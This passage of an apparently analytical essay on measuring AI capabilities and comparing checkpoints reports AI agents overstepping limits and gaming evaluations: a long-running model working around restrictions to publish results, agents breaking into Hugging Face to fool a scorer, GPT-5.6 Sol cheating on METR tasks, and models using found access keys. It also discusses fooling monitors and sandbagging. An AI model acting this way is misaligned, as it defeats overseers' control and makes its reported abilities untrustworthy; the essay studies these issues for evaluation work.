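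Better methods can also improve an agent's performance at training models. The TrainExplorer scaffold gave GLM-5.2, an open model, a library of over 300 research papers and made it change one part of its training method at a time, which raised its score by seven points. Without this help, agents tended to settle on a method early and refine it. GLM-5.2 switched to a different training strategy in 9.5% of cases in Claude Code, compared with 37.5% in TrainExplorer. A model trying to improve itself would have to notice this weakness on its own, whereas here people noticed and corrected it.

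Fine-tuning on about a thousand examples can make a model much better at training other models. In *Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo*, Gao, Yu and colleagues (2026) recorded stronger models training other models, and kept 324 sessions that avoided common mistakes and produced a measurable improvement. They split these into 1,240 examples and used them to fine-tune Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, an open model. Its score on the same benchmark rose from 13.1 to 30.0, about the level they measured for GLM-5.2 and GPT-5.5.

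This result supports part of the thousand-example argument. Before the fine-tuning, Qwen scored lower as a trainer than a few solved examples in the prompt had, so it would have been a poor teacher for itself. The result also shows how little an outside teacher has to supply. The fine-tuning examples came from models that already had the skill, so the experiment can't show how much of the skill was latent in Qwen and how much Gao and colleagues added.

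Rank and colleagues caught some agents in the original benchmark taking shortcuts to a high score, such as training on the test questions, submitting a model that someone else had trained, and using access keys they came across to generate data without permission. The benchmark treats training on the test and swapping the model as cheating, and gives such runs the untrained model's score. In a real attempt, however, using a system that already has the missing skill would be a good substitute for self-elicitation, and would often take fewer resources.

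### Strategies that people would not think to elicit

Clymer doubts evaluators' assumption that a model performs best when it is trained on human demonstrations of a task. On RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, models checked their score about eight times as often as human experts did, so a model that imitated the experts might do worse than one that followed its own habits. Models also know a great deal about what is on the internet. A model might recognise the owner of an anonymous account from the style of the posts, and use this to convince an AI monitor that the situation was not a test, so that the monitor let unsafe actions pass. An evaluator in a hurry would be unlikely to find a similar fact.

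RL can discover such strategies without anyone describing them, but only if its search comes across them, and there are a huge number of possible ways to do something like hide messages in ordinary text. Clymer adds that if a future model could keep learning for a month by updating an internal memory, developers might have no practical way to train it over such long periods, and so no way to bring out what it would have learned by the end.

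These objections matter least for tasks such as breaking into software, where a program can check success and RL can search widely. They matter more for manipulating people or evading monitors, because evaluators have fewer good demonstrations and less idea of what strong performance looks like. Fine-tuning can also overstate what a model could do untaught. Clymer expects that even GPT-2, a weak model from 2019, could learn to misbehave whenever a certain year appeared in its prompt. A test that taught the model this behavior would reveal little about what it could do without that training.

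### Stolen weights call for a different budget

Evaluators test a model with the methods they have at the time, and those methods later improve. As long as the weights stay on its servers, the developer can follow Clymer's proposal to rerun its tests whenever scaffolds or training methods advance, and respond if the model has become more dangerous. This in effect treats deployment as a series of short periods in which conditions stay fixed, so the bounding adversary only has to beat what a model or an attacker could do within the current period.

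A developer can't apply this remedy to a model that has been stolen. In the debate over fine-tuning, another researcher described a case in which a model's test results look reassuring, so its developer guards it lightly and a hostile state steals it. Two years later, better elicitation makes the stolen model dangerous. To cover this case, a developer would have to estimate what a future human team could elicit with free access to the weights. That team could do everything an evaluator can, and could also wait for better methods. Clymer thinks a developer probably can't find a stand-in for the whole machine-learning research community.

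The researcher who had defended fine-tuning conceded that fixed limits have a related problem. If a developer promises to stop when a model crosses some line, later elicitation may reveal that an existing model has already crossed it, and people find it much harder to delete a finished model than to cancel a planned one. The researcher still thought progress in elicitation would slow enough for a generous safety margin to cover any capabilities discovered later, but was unsure.

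Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, whose weights are public, scored about 13 as released on a benchmark of skill at training other models. Researchers at three universities and ByteDance then more than doubled that score. Someone with stolen weights could have done the same.

A developer therefore needs one estimate of what the model could do on its own behalf and another of what a thief could do with its weights. The developer can base the first on present conditions and update it when they change. For the second, the developer has to forecast how much elicitation will improve over the years in which the weights remain useful, so a test that is adequate for the first estimate may be far too weak for the second.

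### How much does trying harder change performance?

Evaluators also need to know how much of its ability a model was using when they tested it. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, treat this as something to measure in its own right. They define goal-directedness (GD) as a model's propensity to use the resources and capabilities it has to achieve a given goal:

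GD = (actual score − random score) / (score with full use of its capabilities − random score)

Suppose a model has to build the tallest possible tower from two of five blocks. Choosing at random gives an average height of 15 cm, and the model would reach 17.3 cm if it used all its skill at measuring. If it reaches 16.5 cm, it has gained 1.5 cm of a possible 2.3 cm over random choice, so its goal-directedness is about 0.65. A model that is bad at measuring can still score 1 if it does as well as its skill allows.

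It is difficult to find out what a model would achieve if it fully used its capabilities. Everitt and colleagues estimated this by breaking each task into parts and testing the parts separately. In the tower task, the model could measure a block any number of times, but every measurement had a random error of about 10%. For an 8 cm block, the typical error is 0.8 cm, and averaging 16 measurements cuts it to 0.2 cm. They first asked each model only to estimate a block's height. Then they simulated how tall its towers would be if it measured equally well during the full task, and compared this with the towers it built. Other tasks asked for two towers of nearly equal height, sometimes with distractions and with some of the model's actions replaced by random ones.

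Eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran 30 times in every setting. Most failed to use their abilities fully on at least some tasks, though Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest. Every model took fewer measurements when estimating heights was one step of a larger task than when it was the whole task. Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote that it should probably measure each block several times, but moved on after measuring each one once. The models' ranking stayed roughly the same across tasks, and largely matched how willing they were to rebuild a tower that kept falling down.

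Gemini 2.0 Flash built slightly taller towers when told to "really go for it" and shorter ones when told that its answer didn't matter. Even with encouragement, its towers were well below the height its measuring skill would have allowed, so asking a model to do its best may not be enough to show what it can do.

The method has several weaknesses. If a model doesn't see how the parts fit together, its poor planning looks like poor effort, though judging by the records, the models nearly always had the right general idea. Developers may also have trained the models to keep their answers short, which would discourage repeated measurement. The tests date from spring 2025, and Everitt and colleagues could not properly include models trained to reason at length, because these kept making up the results of their own actions. The shortfall may be much larger or smaller in current models.

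The study measured effort only towards the goal in the prompt, so a model that put little effort into stacking blocks might work much harder at something else, or might put little effort into everything. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) warns that good behaviour becomes weaker evidence of a model's aims as models improve, because a model with other aims may be helpful when that serves them.

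### A model that keeps going

More recently, OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) described a model built to work by itself for very long periods. When a restriction blocked their work, earlier models had usually stopped and gone back to the user. This one often kept trying, and sometimes looked for ways around the restriction. During one internal test, it had instructions to share its results only inside the company, but the rules of the public benchmark it was working on called for participants to publish theirs. Earlier models had given up on that part of the task, but this one spent an hour finding a gap in its restrictions and then published its results.

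OpenAI's existing tests had not caught this behaviour. The company paused access and built new tests from the incidents. It also added a monitor that follows a whole course of action, because steps that look harmless individually can add up to something no one would approve. It then restored limited access.

This is good evidence that a short test can miss what a persistent model will do in an hour. It is weaker evidence that persistence made the difference, because OpenAI was comparing different models, and the new one may also have been better at finding such gaps. A cleaner experiment would keep knowledge fixed and vary only persistence. The distinction matters less for risk, because the deployed model would have both the persistence and any extra knowledge.

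### What drove the agents in the Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a test of hacking skills broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents isolated from one another, but about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate, and about 700 took part in the attack. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), Wijk and Cotra of METR and Greenblatt of Redwood Research examined what the agents did and how they explained it in their reasoning.

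OpenAI had unintentionally given many of the agents impossible tasks. These agents looked for a way to get a passing score anyway. They expected an automated scorer to check how they had reached their answers, so they tried to learn how it worked and how to fool it. This led to the attack on Hugging Face, where they looked for clues about the scorer. They seem to have prioritized finding those clues over finding legitimate solutions.

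The agents also helped each other. Many joined the attack because they thought the search would help the whole group and were generally inclined to help their "peers", even though they realised that the attack was outside their task and unethical. Some ran experiments that were likely to make them fail their own tasks, because the results would be useful to others. At the height of the attack, over 90% of the agents then active in the group took part. The copy of the report on LessWrong quotes the reasoning of one agent that recognised the activity as malicious and decided not to join.

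The incident is relevant to each condition for operational capability. The agents kept trying where a less persistent system would have reported that the task was impossible. They divided up the work and built shared tools, which improved their performance without further training. Wijk and colleagues judge that the group reached some goals that even a very long-lived agent of similar ability would probably not have reached alone. A test of one isolated agent would have underestimated the group. The agents also ran out of time. Activity fell sharply when many runs ended, including those of all the main coordinators the investigators had identified, and when the break-in had yielded nothing useful about the scorer.

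It is again hard to say how much of this was due to effort. The agents ran on several models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and an internal model that the report calls highly persistent, and nobody varied persistence while holding skill constant. The three investigators spent a total of six days at OpenAI and had over a thousand full transcripts. But they focused on one week, did not examine earlier incidents during training, and relied partly on the agents' written reasoning, which may not reflect everything that influenced the agents.

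None of the agents' known aims amounted to gaining lasting power. They wanted passing scores, for themselves and for each other. Many showed an interest in altering the records of their own actions, but in the cases the investigators saw, the stated purpose was always to fool the automated scorer, not people. The agents lost interest in Hugging Face partly because access to it had not helped with the score. An agent that valued the access for its own sake would have had a reason to keep it. OpenAI found that its models remembered instructions less well over long sessions, and that training them to remember better kept them within bounds for longer. At least some of the unwanted behaviour of its long-running model may therefore have come from losing track of instructions while working hard on an assigned task.

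This offers little comfort, because the agents were willing to do things they had recognised as wrong for a goal as small as a test score, and the same persistence and cooperation would be just as useful for a larger one. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, one of the investigators called the incident a major warning shot. But willingness to cheat on a test is poor evidence of willingness to seize power, and the incident can't show how hard these models would work towards an aim they did not have. METR wants investigators of such incidents to examine whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances and whether particular RL runs had reinforced the behaviour, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. It thinks a full investigation could take weeks or months.

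## How can the model before the run be compared fairly with the model after it?

The checkpoints from before and after a run each have their own elicitation curve, so the effect of the run at a budget e is

Δ(e) = C(new, e) − C(old, e)

The effect of a training run therefore also varies with elicitation effort, so any estimate of how much capability the run added has to include how hard the evaluators tried. In the following invented example, evaluators give two checkpoints the same set of hacking tasks.

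| Elicitation | Old checkpoint | New checkpoint | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting only | 10% | 45% | 35 points |
| Prompting and a good scaffold | 40% | 52% | 12 points |
| Prompting, scaffold and fine-tuning | 55% | 57% | 2 points |

A team that only writes prompts would correctly report a very large jump, while a team that fine-tunes would correctly report almost no change. The most likely explanation is that the old checkpoint already had most of the skill but needed training to show it, and the new run supplied that training. This matters a great deal for ordinary users, few of whom fine-tune anything, but little for a thief who has stolen the weights and knows how to train models, because that thief could already reach 55% with the old checkpoint. A small gap at a large elicitation budget is therefore not reassuring in itself, because it may mean that the old checkpoint was more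 dangerous than its developer had thought.

If the two models get different amounts of elicitation effort, the same table can show a large gain or a loss. The new checkpoint with a scaffold scores 42 points higher than the old one with prompts, but the new one with prompts scores 10 points lower than the old one with fine-tuning. Developers can easily make this mistake because they usually test each version when it comes out, with whatever methods they have at the time. In Barnett and Thiergart's example, a better scaffold raised the share of a set of software flaws that GPT-4 Turbo could exploit from 5% to 71%. Suppose a developer had tested a successor with the better scaffold, found that it exploited 75%, and compared that with the old 5%. The developer would have credited the training run with a gain of 70 points, 66 of which came from the scaffold.

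### Gains that appear only at large budgets

More effort can also widen the gap. Suppose two checkpoints both succeed on 5% of tasks with 2 million tokens per attempt, but with 50 million the old one reaches 8% and the new one 30%. A test limited to 2 million tokens would find no difference. AISI used the same two figures, 5% and 30%, to illustrate how a low limit could hide that a model had crossed a danger threshold.

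Something similar happened on The Last Ones, AISI's 32-step simulated network attack. *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compares seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026. With 10 million tokens, GPT-4o completed 1.7 steps on average and Claude Opus 4.6 completed 9.8, a gap of about 8 steps. With 100 million tokens, Opus 4.6 averaged 16 steps. AISI didn't test GPT-4o with 100 million tokens, but its progress had leveled off well before 10 million, according to Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). If GPT-4o would have stayed at 1.7 steps, the gap at 100 million tokens is about 14 steps. The two models come from different companies and were released 18 months apart, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of any one training run, but it does show how much the token limit can change the measured gap.

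McFadyen and colleagues studied why newer models do better at large budgets. They gave each model five attempts at every task and separated three kinds of improvement. Reach is the share of tasks that a model solves in at least two of the five attempts. Reliability is how often it solves the tasks within its reach. Efficiency is how few tokens it needs to solve them. Newer models had greater reach on all six benchmarks, and the gains on the cyber tasks, FrontierMath and TerminalBench were largest for the harder tasks. Reliability improved on every benchmark except HealthBench, and efficiency improved on four of the six.

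A developer comparing two checkpoints would want to know whether reach, reliability or efficiency had changed. Greater reach means the model can do things it previously couldn't, at least within the budget tested. Greater reliability may be just as dangerous in a plan with many steps. Efficiency is harder to compare fairly, because a model that solves harder tasks will use more tokens on average even if it now uses fewer on every easy task. McFadyen and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis using only tasks that all the models could solve, and found broadly the same pattern.

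The evidence that newer models gain more from each additional token is mixed. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* reports that the curves shift upward over time and the largest useful token budget grows, but the gain per token shows no consistent trend. If so, the gap between the two models would stay roughly constant while both improve with more tokens, then widen once the older one stops improving. Either way, a comparison that ends before the older model's curve flattens may miss much of the difference.

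### When the budget is as large as the run

At the other extreme, a sufficiently large budget makes the difference disappear. Let r stand for everything the run used, including its computing power, data and expert time. Anyone with the old checkpoint and a budget of r can repeat the run and end up with the new checkpoint. With a further budget of e, they can then elicit the new checkpoint's abilities as usual. It follows that

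C(old, r + e) ≥ C(new, e)

The new checkpoint's advantage is therefore never worth more than the cost of the run. The inequality also limits the gap at any budget b that is at least as large as r:

Δ(b) ≤ C(new, b) − C(new, b − r)

The right-hand side is what the last r of the budget adds to the new checkpoint's score. Once the new checkpoint's curve has levelled off, this is zero, and the old checkpoint does at least as well. (Reinforcement learning involves chance, so a real repetition would produce a similar model and not an identical one. But C is the best score that anyone could get, and the original run shows that this outcome was possible.)

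This result holds whether the run taught the model nothing or taught it to break into banks, so it can't be used to judge the run's importance. It matters in practice mainly for small runs. Evaluators who spend 5,000 GPU-hours fine-tuning each checkpoint will hardly affect a comparison across a run of a million GPU-hours, but they could easily eliminate the difference made by a run of 4,000. Almost any fine-tuning would be larger than the single gradient step that Barak saw in the Sable story, so fine-tuning both checkpoints would probably make them perform equally on a test, whatever the step had done.

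Evaluators could also erase the difference with less compute by fine-tuning the old checkpoint on successful attempts written by the new one. This would be a reasonable way to find out how easily somebody could copy the new skill, but a poor way to find out what the old checkpoint could already do, because the fine-tuning would pass on the results of the run.

The most informative comparisons therefore use much less training than the run did, but as many tokens as the evaluators can provide, since extra tokens don't change the weights. Prompting alone isn't enough, because part of the gap between the two models may then come from formatting or from a habit of giving up early. A modest amount of fine-tuning can remove these obstacles without repeating the run. Within this range, the gap that matters most for a takeover attempt is the one at the budget that represents a model acting on its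 own behalf.

### A protocol

Evaluators can avoid most of these problems by settling the conditions before they look at any results.

1. Freeze both checkpoints, along with their system prompts and filters, and record exactly which versions they are. A company may test several checkpoints under one product name.
2. Test the old checkpoint again with current methods instead of using its published score.
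3. Choose several budgets that cover a wide range, and use the same ones for both checkpoints. Count input, output and reasoning tokens in the same way.
4. Tune the prompts, tools and any training separately for each checkpoint, with equal time and skill.
5. Keep the final test tasks out of the tuning and out of the run's own training data.
6. Fix the scoring rules, including what happens after a crash, a refusal or an attempt to cheat.
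7. Report both curves in full, with their uncertainty, even if the gap turns out to be small.

Much of this is already accepted practice. METR asks evaluators to run their whole procedure on a reference model, such as GPT-4, and check that the score is about what they expect. The old checkpoint can serve as that reference, and if it scores much lower than it did before, the evaluators have probably made a mistake. AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* describes a checklist that calls for a suitable baseline, a specific type of analysis and a small pilot study. AISI's researchers also report experiments that found nothing, partly to save colleagues from repeating them.

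Tuning the prompts and scaffold separately for each model is more controversial, at least in practice. McFadyen and colleagues used the same prompts and scaffold for every model they compared, which makes the experiment easy to repeat and prevents one model from benefiting from a cleverer setup. But a shared scaffold can still favour one checkpoint, for example if the run trained the new one on the scaffold's tool format. Some of the gap would then reflect familiarity with the format. Separate tuning corrects for this but depends on the evaluators' effort, and they may know the old model better after months of working with it. Running both comparisons is sensible when money allows. If the gap is large with a shared scaffold and small after separate tuning, the run mostly made the skill easier to use.

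METR's guidelines include checking that a new model is not noticeably worse than previous generations at following instructions and using its tools. If it is, the evaluators have probably set it up badly, and a low score would be weak evidence that the run added nothing. A much higher score on the development tasks than on the test tasks may mean that the evaluators have fitted their methods too closely to the development tasks. METR suggests also testing an agent with less tuning, to see whether the extra tuning is lowering the test score.

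Leaked test tasks are a greater danger in this comparison than in an ordinary test. If benchmark answers entered the training data during the run, only the new checkpoint has trained on them, so the leak can widen the measured gap between the two checkpoints. McFadyen and colleagues warn that their newer models may have trained on some of the public FrontierMath problems they used. METR advises evaluators to look for specific signs of memorisation before excluding a task with a high score. For instance, a model might quote a known solution at length, or write a complex program correctly in one go when the task normally takes several rounds of debugging. Evaluators who exclude surprising successes without such signs could miss the abilities they set out to find.

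Even if both models get the same total number of tokens, the evaluator must decide how to divide them. McFadyen and colleagues compared ten short attempts with one long one, and found that older models tended to gain more from the split than newer ones on all five benchmarks. They tested only six models, so the pattern is tentative. But an evaluator may well find a smaller gap between two checkpoints with ten short attempts than with one long attempt.

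### Scoring a model that cheats

The choice of which submission to score can change a comparison. McFadyen and colleagues scored each attempt by its best submission. In tests without feedback, scores fell on most benchmarks when they counted only the first or last submission instead. Scores fell most on HealthBench, where models often found a good answer and then replaced it with a worse one. They didn't fall on SWE-Bench Pro, because models that found a correct answer kept it. If one checkpoint replaces good answers with worse ones more often than the other, the scoring rule will affect the gap between them.

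Cheating has caused a much larger problem. In June, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on a suite of software tasks to estimate its 50% time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested in the same scaffold. In some tasks, it hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed the contents of a secret test. In another, it extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer.

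METR normally counts cheating as failure, which gave a time horizon of 11.3 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5 to 40. When it discarded the cheating attempts, the estimate rose to 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400, because it had no data left for several of the most informative long tasks. When it counted them as successes, the estimate was over 270 hours, far beyond what the suite can reliably measure. METR considered none of the three figures robust.

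The largest estimate is about 24 times the smallest, even though both use the same weights and recorded attempts. The choice of how to count cheating also changes how the model compares with others. With cheating counted as failure, GPT-5.6 Sol was roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. METR concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far ahead of other leading models at software and research, but based this on benchmark scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend. OpenAI had the right to review METR's post before publication, though METR said the review had not changed its conclusions.

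Scoring cheating by the same rule for both checkpoints isn't enough to make the comparison fair. Suppose each can solve 50 of 100 tasks without cheating. The old one never cheats, while the new one cheats on 20 tasks chosen without regard to difficulty, 10 of which it could have solved. The new checkpoint scores 40% if cheating counts as failure, which makes it look worse than the old one, and 60% if cheating counts as success. Discarding the 20 tasks gives 40 out of 80, or 50%, which is correct. But suppose the new checkpoint cheats only on tasks it can't solve. Counting those 20 attempts as failures then gives the correct 50%, and discarding them gives 50 out of 80, or about 63%. None of these rules is right in both cases, and evaluators usually can't tell which case they are in.

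Closing the loophole and running the task again would be better. METR's 2024 guidelines already call for this when a bug in a task causes a failure, and it also works when a bug causes a false success. When there isn't time, evaluators can report a score that doesn't count cheats as successes, along with a separate count of successful cheats. That count is also useful because finding a hidden test and getting into it is a minor form of hacking. METR believes that the prompts and the wording of a task can also affect how often a model cheats, so evaluators should keep the wording the same for both checkpoints. None of these rules would correct for a new version that deliberately underperforms.

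Discretion over which attempts to repeat or exclude creates a similar problem. METR says that evaluators should never use it to lower a model's total, and treats a marked fall in the score after such corrections as evidence of gaming. In a before-and-after comparison, a developer who wants to show that a run was harmless could also be generous to the old checkpoint. It helps if the people who decide about individual attempts don't know which checkpoint produced them.

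### How many tasks does it take?

Two checkpoints with the same ability will rarely get the same score, even under matched conditions. A model may solve a task on one attempt and fail on the next, and a different selection of tasks would have given a different average. Evaluators need enough tasks to tell a real difference in ability from chance.

The usual standard allows a 5% chance of reporting a difference when there is none, and asks for an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of a given size. That 80% is the test's power. If different tasks go to each checkpoint and the success rate p is similar for both, the number of tasks needed per checkpoint to detect a gap d is about

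n ≈ 2p(1 − p) × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d²

For a gap of 5 points near a success rate of 50%, this gives 2 × 0.25 × 7.85 / 0.0025, or about 1,570 tasks for each checkpoint. Few suites of long, realistic tasks are near that size. The suite METR used for GPT-5.6 Sol has 228 tasks, so an unpaired comparison would reliably detect only gaps of about 13 points or more. To halve the detectable gap, evaluators need four times as many tasks.

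Evaluators can get a better comparison by giving both checkpoints the same tasks and comparing the results task by task, which statisticians call pairing. Only the tasks where the results differ then help show which checkpoint is better. Suppose that in a suite of 228 tasks, both checkpoints solve 97, neither solves another 97, the new one alone solves 24, and the old one alone solves 10. The new checkpoint is 6 percentage points ahead. An analysis that ignores the pairing gives a p-value of about 0.19, meaning that if the checkpoints were equally good, chance would produce a gap at least this large about 19% of the time. An analysis of only the 34 tasks where the results differ gives a p-value of about 0.02, which is how often 34 flips of a fair coin would split at least as unevenly as 24 to 10.

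Two checkpoints of one model should agree on most tasks, so pairing is likely to be especially helpful here. If the checkpoints differ on 15% of tasks, evaluators need about 470 tasks to detect a 5-point gap, less than a third of the number they would need without pairing. With 228 tasks, they could detect a gap of about 7 points. Evaluators can run a pilot study to estimate roughly how often the checkpoints differ, and so how many tasks the full test needs.

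Running each task several times reduces the noise from the model's inconsistency, but it doesn't make up for a small or unrepresentative selection of tasks. A developer who runs six long tasks ten times each learns a good deal about those six but much less about other long tasks. Similar tasks also provide less evidence than their number suggests. In METR's study of GPT-4, for instance, a run that taught the model to repair servers would probably have raised its score on all the server tasks at once. A developer who compares checkpoints on 20 independent benchmarks should also expect about one false alarm even if the run changed nothing, which is a good reason to name the main benchmark and budget in advance.

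Running more attempts doesn't help when the tasks are too easy. In May 2026, AISI reported that on the six longest tasks in its narrow cyber suite, Mythos Preview succeeded on every attempt with a limit of only 2.5 million tokens per task. GPT-5.5 did so on five of the six, and on the last one too when AISI removed the limit. A stronger successor to Mythos Preview could not have scored any higher on those tasks. Epoch AI believes this is one reason some people thought GPT-5.5 was as good at hacking as Mythos Preview. Scores on many of the first benchmarks to compare them were already close to the maximum, and newer benchmarks on which higher scores were still possible, such as ExploitBench and ExploitGym, revealed a large gap.

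The highest achievable score may also be well below 100%. ExploitGym tests whether models can use real software flaws to run code of their choice, and estimates that this is possible for only 60–70% of the flaws. Two checkpoints that both score 64% might look mediocre even though they have solved nearly every solvable task. If the tasks are too hard, two checkpoints can both score zero even though one is much closer to success. A before-and-after comparison therefore needs some tasks that the old checkpoint sometimes solves and some that it has never solved.

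Finding no significant difference between two checkpoints does not show that they are equivalent. If the new checkpoint scores 2 points higher on 228 unpaired tasks, the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about −7 to +11 points, which is consistent with both no effect and a 10-point gain. METR's improved scaffold for GPT-4, for example, produced an eight-point gain that was not statistically significant, but an unpaired test of that size would reliably detect only gains of about 13 points or more.

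To argue that a run was harmless, a developer has to state how large a gain would matter and then rule out anything larger. Suppose a 5-point gain would matter and the run in fact changed nothing. The developer would need about 1,240 unpaired tasks per checkpoint for an 80% chance of ruling out such a gain, using a one-sided test with a 5% error rate. With a smaller suite, the test will often be inconclusive. A developer that treated finding no significant difference as reassuring would also have an incentive to test badly, because the easiest way to get that result is to run a small test with few tokens.

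Evaluators often have to compare models using estimates with wide uncertainty intervals. METR called OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max a "low-risk incremental improvement" over earlier models. It estimated the model's time horizon at 162 minutes, with an interval from 75 to 350 minutes, so the top of the range was nearly five times the bottom. That measurement alone could hardly have supported the word "incremental", and METR also relied on the absence of risk-critical changes to the model's architecture, its training incentives or what it had access to.

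### Two checkpoints of Claude Mythos Preview

AISI has tested two checkpoints of Claude Mythos Preview on The Last Ones, a 32-step attack. The earlier checkpoint finished the attack in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 steps. The later one finished it in 6 of 10. This is close to the comparison a developer would want to make after a run, because an outside body tested two checkpoints of the same model on the same task. Further training appears to have doubled the success rate.

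AISI gave the earlier checkpoint up to 100 million tokens per attempt, and McFadyen and colleagues list the same limit for the later one. AISI did not report whether it changed other parts of the setup, such as the prompts or the scaffold, in the weeks between the two tests.

With so few attempts, however, the difference could easily be chance. Fisher's exact test gives a two-sided p-value of about 0.37, meaning that if the checkpoints were equally good, nine successes in 20 attempts would be split at least this unevenly about 37% of the time. Taken separately, the results are compatible with true success rates of 7% to 65% for the earlier checkpoint and 26% to 88% for the later one. If the true rates were 30% and 60%, AISI would have needed about 42 attempts with each checkpoint for an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

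Other evidence makes a real improvement more likely. AISI has a second simulated network, Cooling Tower, which represents an industrial control system. The later checkpoint completed that attack in 3 of 10 attempts, and no other model, including the earlier checkpoint, had done so. If the earlier checkpoint also made ten attempts there, an exact test that compares the checkpoints within each network and then combines the results gives a p-value of about 0.07. AISI concluded that the later checkpoint was stronger and noted that notable jumps in capability don't always require a new model release.

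Comparing the steps completed would probably be more informative than comparing finished attacks, because counting only finished attacks treats an attempt that stops at step 31 as a failure. The gap may also differ at other token budgets. Only the earlier checkpoint was still improving at 100 million tokens, so it might have narrowed the gap with a larger budget. In that case, part of what the extra training added was the ability to get as far with fewer tokens.

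Epoch AI combined about fifteen cyber benchmarks into a single index. The later checkpoint was roughly seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval from 3 to 13 months. The earlier checkpoint was very close to GPT-5.5, which was about three months ahead, with an interval from 1 to 5. Some people who saw little difference between GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview had been looking at results from the earlier checkpoint, although Anthropic had given its partners the later one. The index suggests that training between the two checkpoints added about four months of ordinary progress, though the intervals overlap. The index also partly depends on AISI's tests, since the simulated networks account for much of the later checkpoint's lead.

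## Does reinforcement learning add abilities or make existing ones easier to use?

The training between the two checkpoints of Claude Mythos Preview may have taught the model new ways to attack a network or made it better at using methods it already knew. Researchers have debated the same question about reinforcement learning in general, mostly using evidence from small open models.

The main test uses pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. Researchers compare the pass@k of a model before RL, usually called the base model, with that of the same model afterwards. If the RL-trained model does better with one attempt but the base model catches up when both have several hundred, then the base model could already produce the solutions, and RL only made it more likely to do so. If the gap remains at large k, RL seems to have added an ability.

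The test needs a limit on k, the number of attempts, because a language model gives every possible text at least a tiny probability. With an astronomical number of attempts, even a program that picked tokens at random would write a correct proof. So "RL added nothing new" always means that RL added nothing new within some number of attempts.

### Base models catch up

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, ran this test on mathematics, programming and questions about images. They studied RL in which a program checks each answer, using open models with 7 to 32 billion weights, mostly from the Qwen2.5 family. The models had up to 128 attempts per problem on some benchmarks and 1,024 on others, including AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition. The RL-trained versions did better with one attempt, but the base models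 overtook them when both had tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a benchmark with many physics problems, the 32-billion-weight base model was about 9 points ahead at 128 attempts.

Yue and colleagues also trained a model themselves, on 2,000 competition problems, and tested it on 821 others.

| Training steps | Solved with one attempt | Solved within 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 10.2% | 69.1% |
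| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% |

RL nearly tripled the model's success rate on the first attempt but slightly reduced the range of problems it could solve at all. The range also shrank on AIME 2024, where a base model solved 23 of the 30 problems and its RL-trained version solved 19, all of them among the 23. RL had made the model's answers less varied, but that explained only part of the drop. When Yue and colleagues made the RL-trained model's output as random as the base model's, it still solved fewer problems.

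The evidence that base models catch up with RL-trained models when given many attempts is stronger than the evidence that they overtake them. Yue and colleagues tried six RL algorithms, and the resulting models solved between 67.0% and 69.7% of the held-out problems at 256 attempts, about the same as the base model. They also found that training a model on a stronger model's worked solutions raised its score at every number of attempts, so their conclusion applies to RL and not to training in general.

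*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) reports a similar result for a small mathematics model. After RL, the model solved 29 school-level problems that the base model got wrong when it always chose the most likely next token. Given 64 varied attempts at each problem, the base model solved all 29 too. An experiment with Llama 2 suggests that training may need to change very little in a model. Researchers had the large base model answer school mathematics problems, but whenever it was unsure of the next token, they took that token from a chat-trained model a tenth of its size. The small model scored 25.5% alone, and the two together scored 46.2%, close to the 48.5% scored by the large model's chat-trained version. The borrowed tokens were mostly linking phrases and contained little of the mathematics.

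### Lucky guesses

Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses at a problem have about a 64% chance (1 − 0.999¹⁰²⁴) of including the right answer. Luck may therefore account for much of a high score at large k.

*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) therefore counted an attempt as a success only if both the answer and the reasoning were correct. The researchers had another model check the reasoning several times, and confirmed some of its judgements by hand. When only the answer had to be correct, the base model caught up, as Yue and colleagues had found. When the reasoning also had to be correct, the RL-trained model stayed ahead at every k up to 1,024 on AIME 2024 and AIME 2025. The base model can't have memorised the 2025 problems, because they came out after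 its training data ended. The RL-trained model gained less on easier benchmarks and nothing on Minerva, perhaps because its training covered only mathematics problems with whole-number answers.

Guessing can't explain everything that Yue and colleagues found, however. They read the base model's correct solutions to the 25 hardest school-level problems it had solved, and found at least one with sound reasoning for 24 of them. Base models also caught up with RL-trained models on programming problems, where it is nearly impossible to pass every test by luck. Wen and colleagues studied only mathematics and used a fairly small model to check solutions. They also offer a proof that RL makes sound reasoning more common, because sound reasoning leads to right answers more often than unsound reasoning does. But the proof describes RL strengthening something the base model already does at least occasionally,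 so both sides could accept it.

### How a run gets past zero

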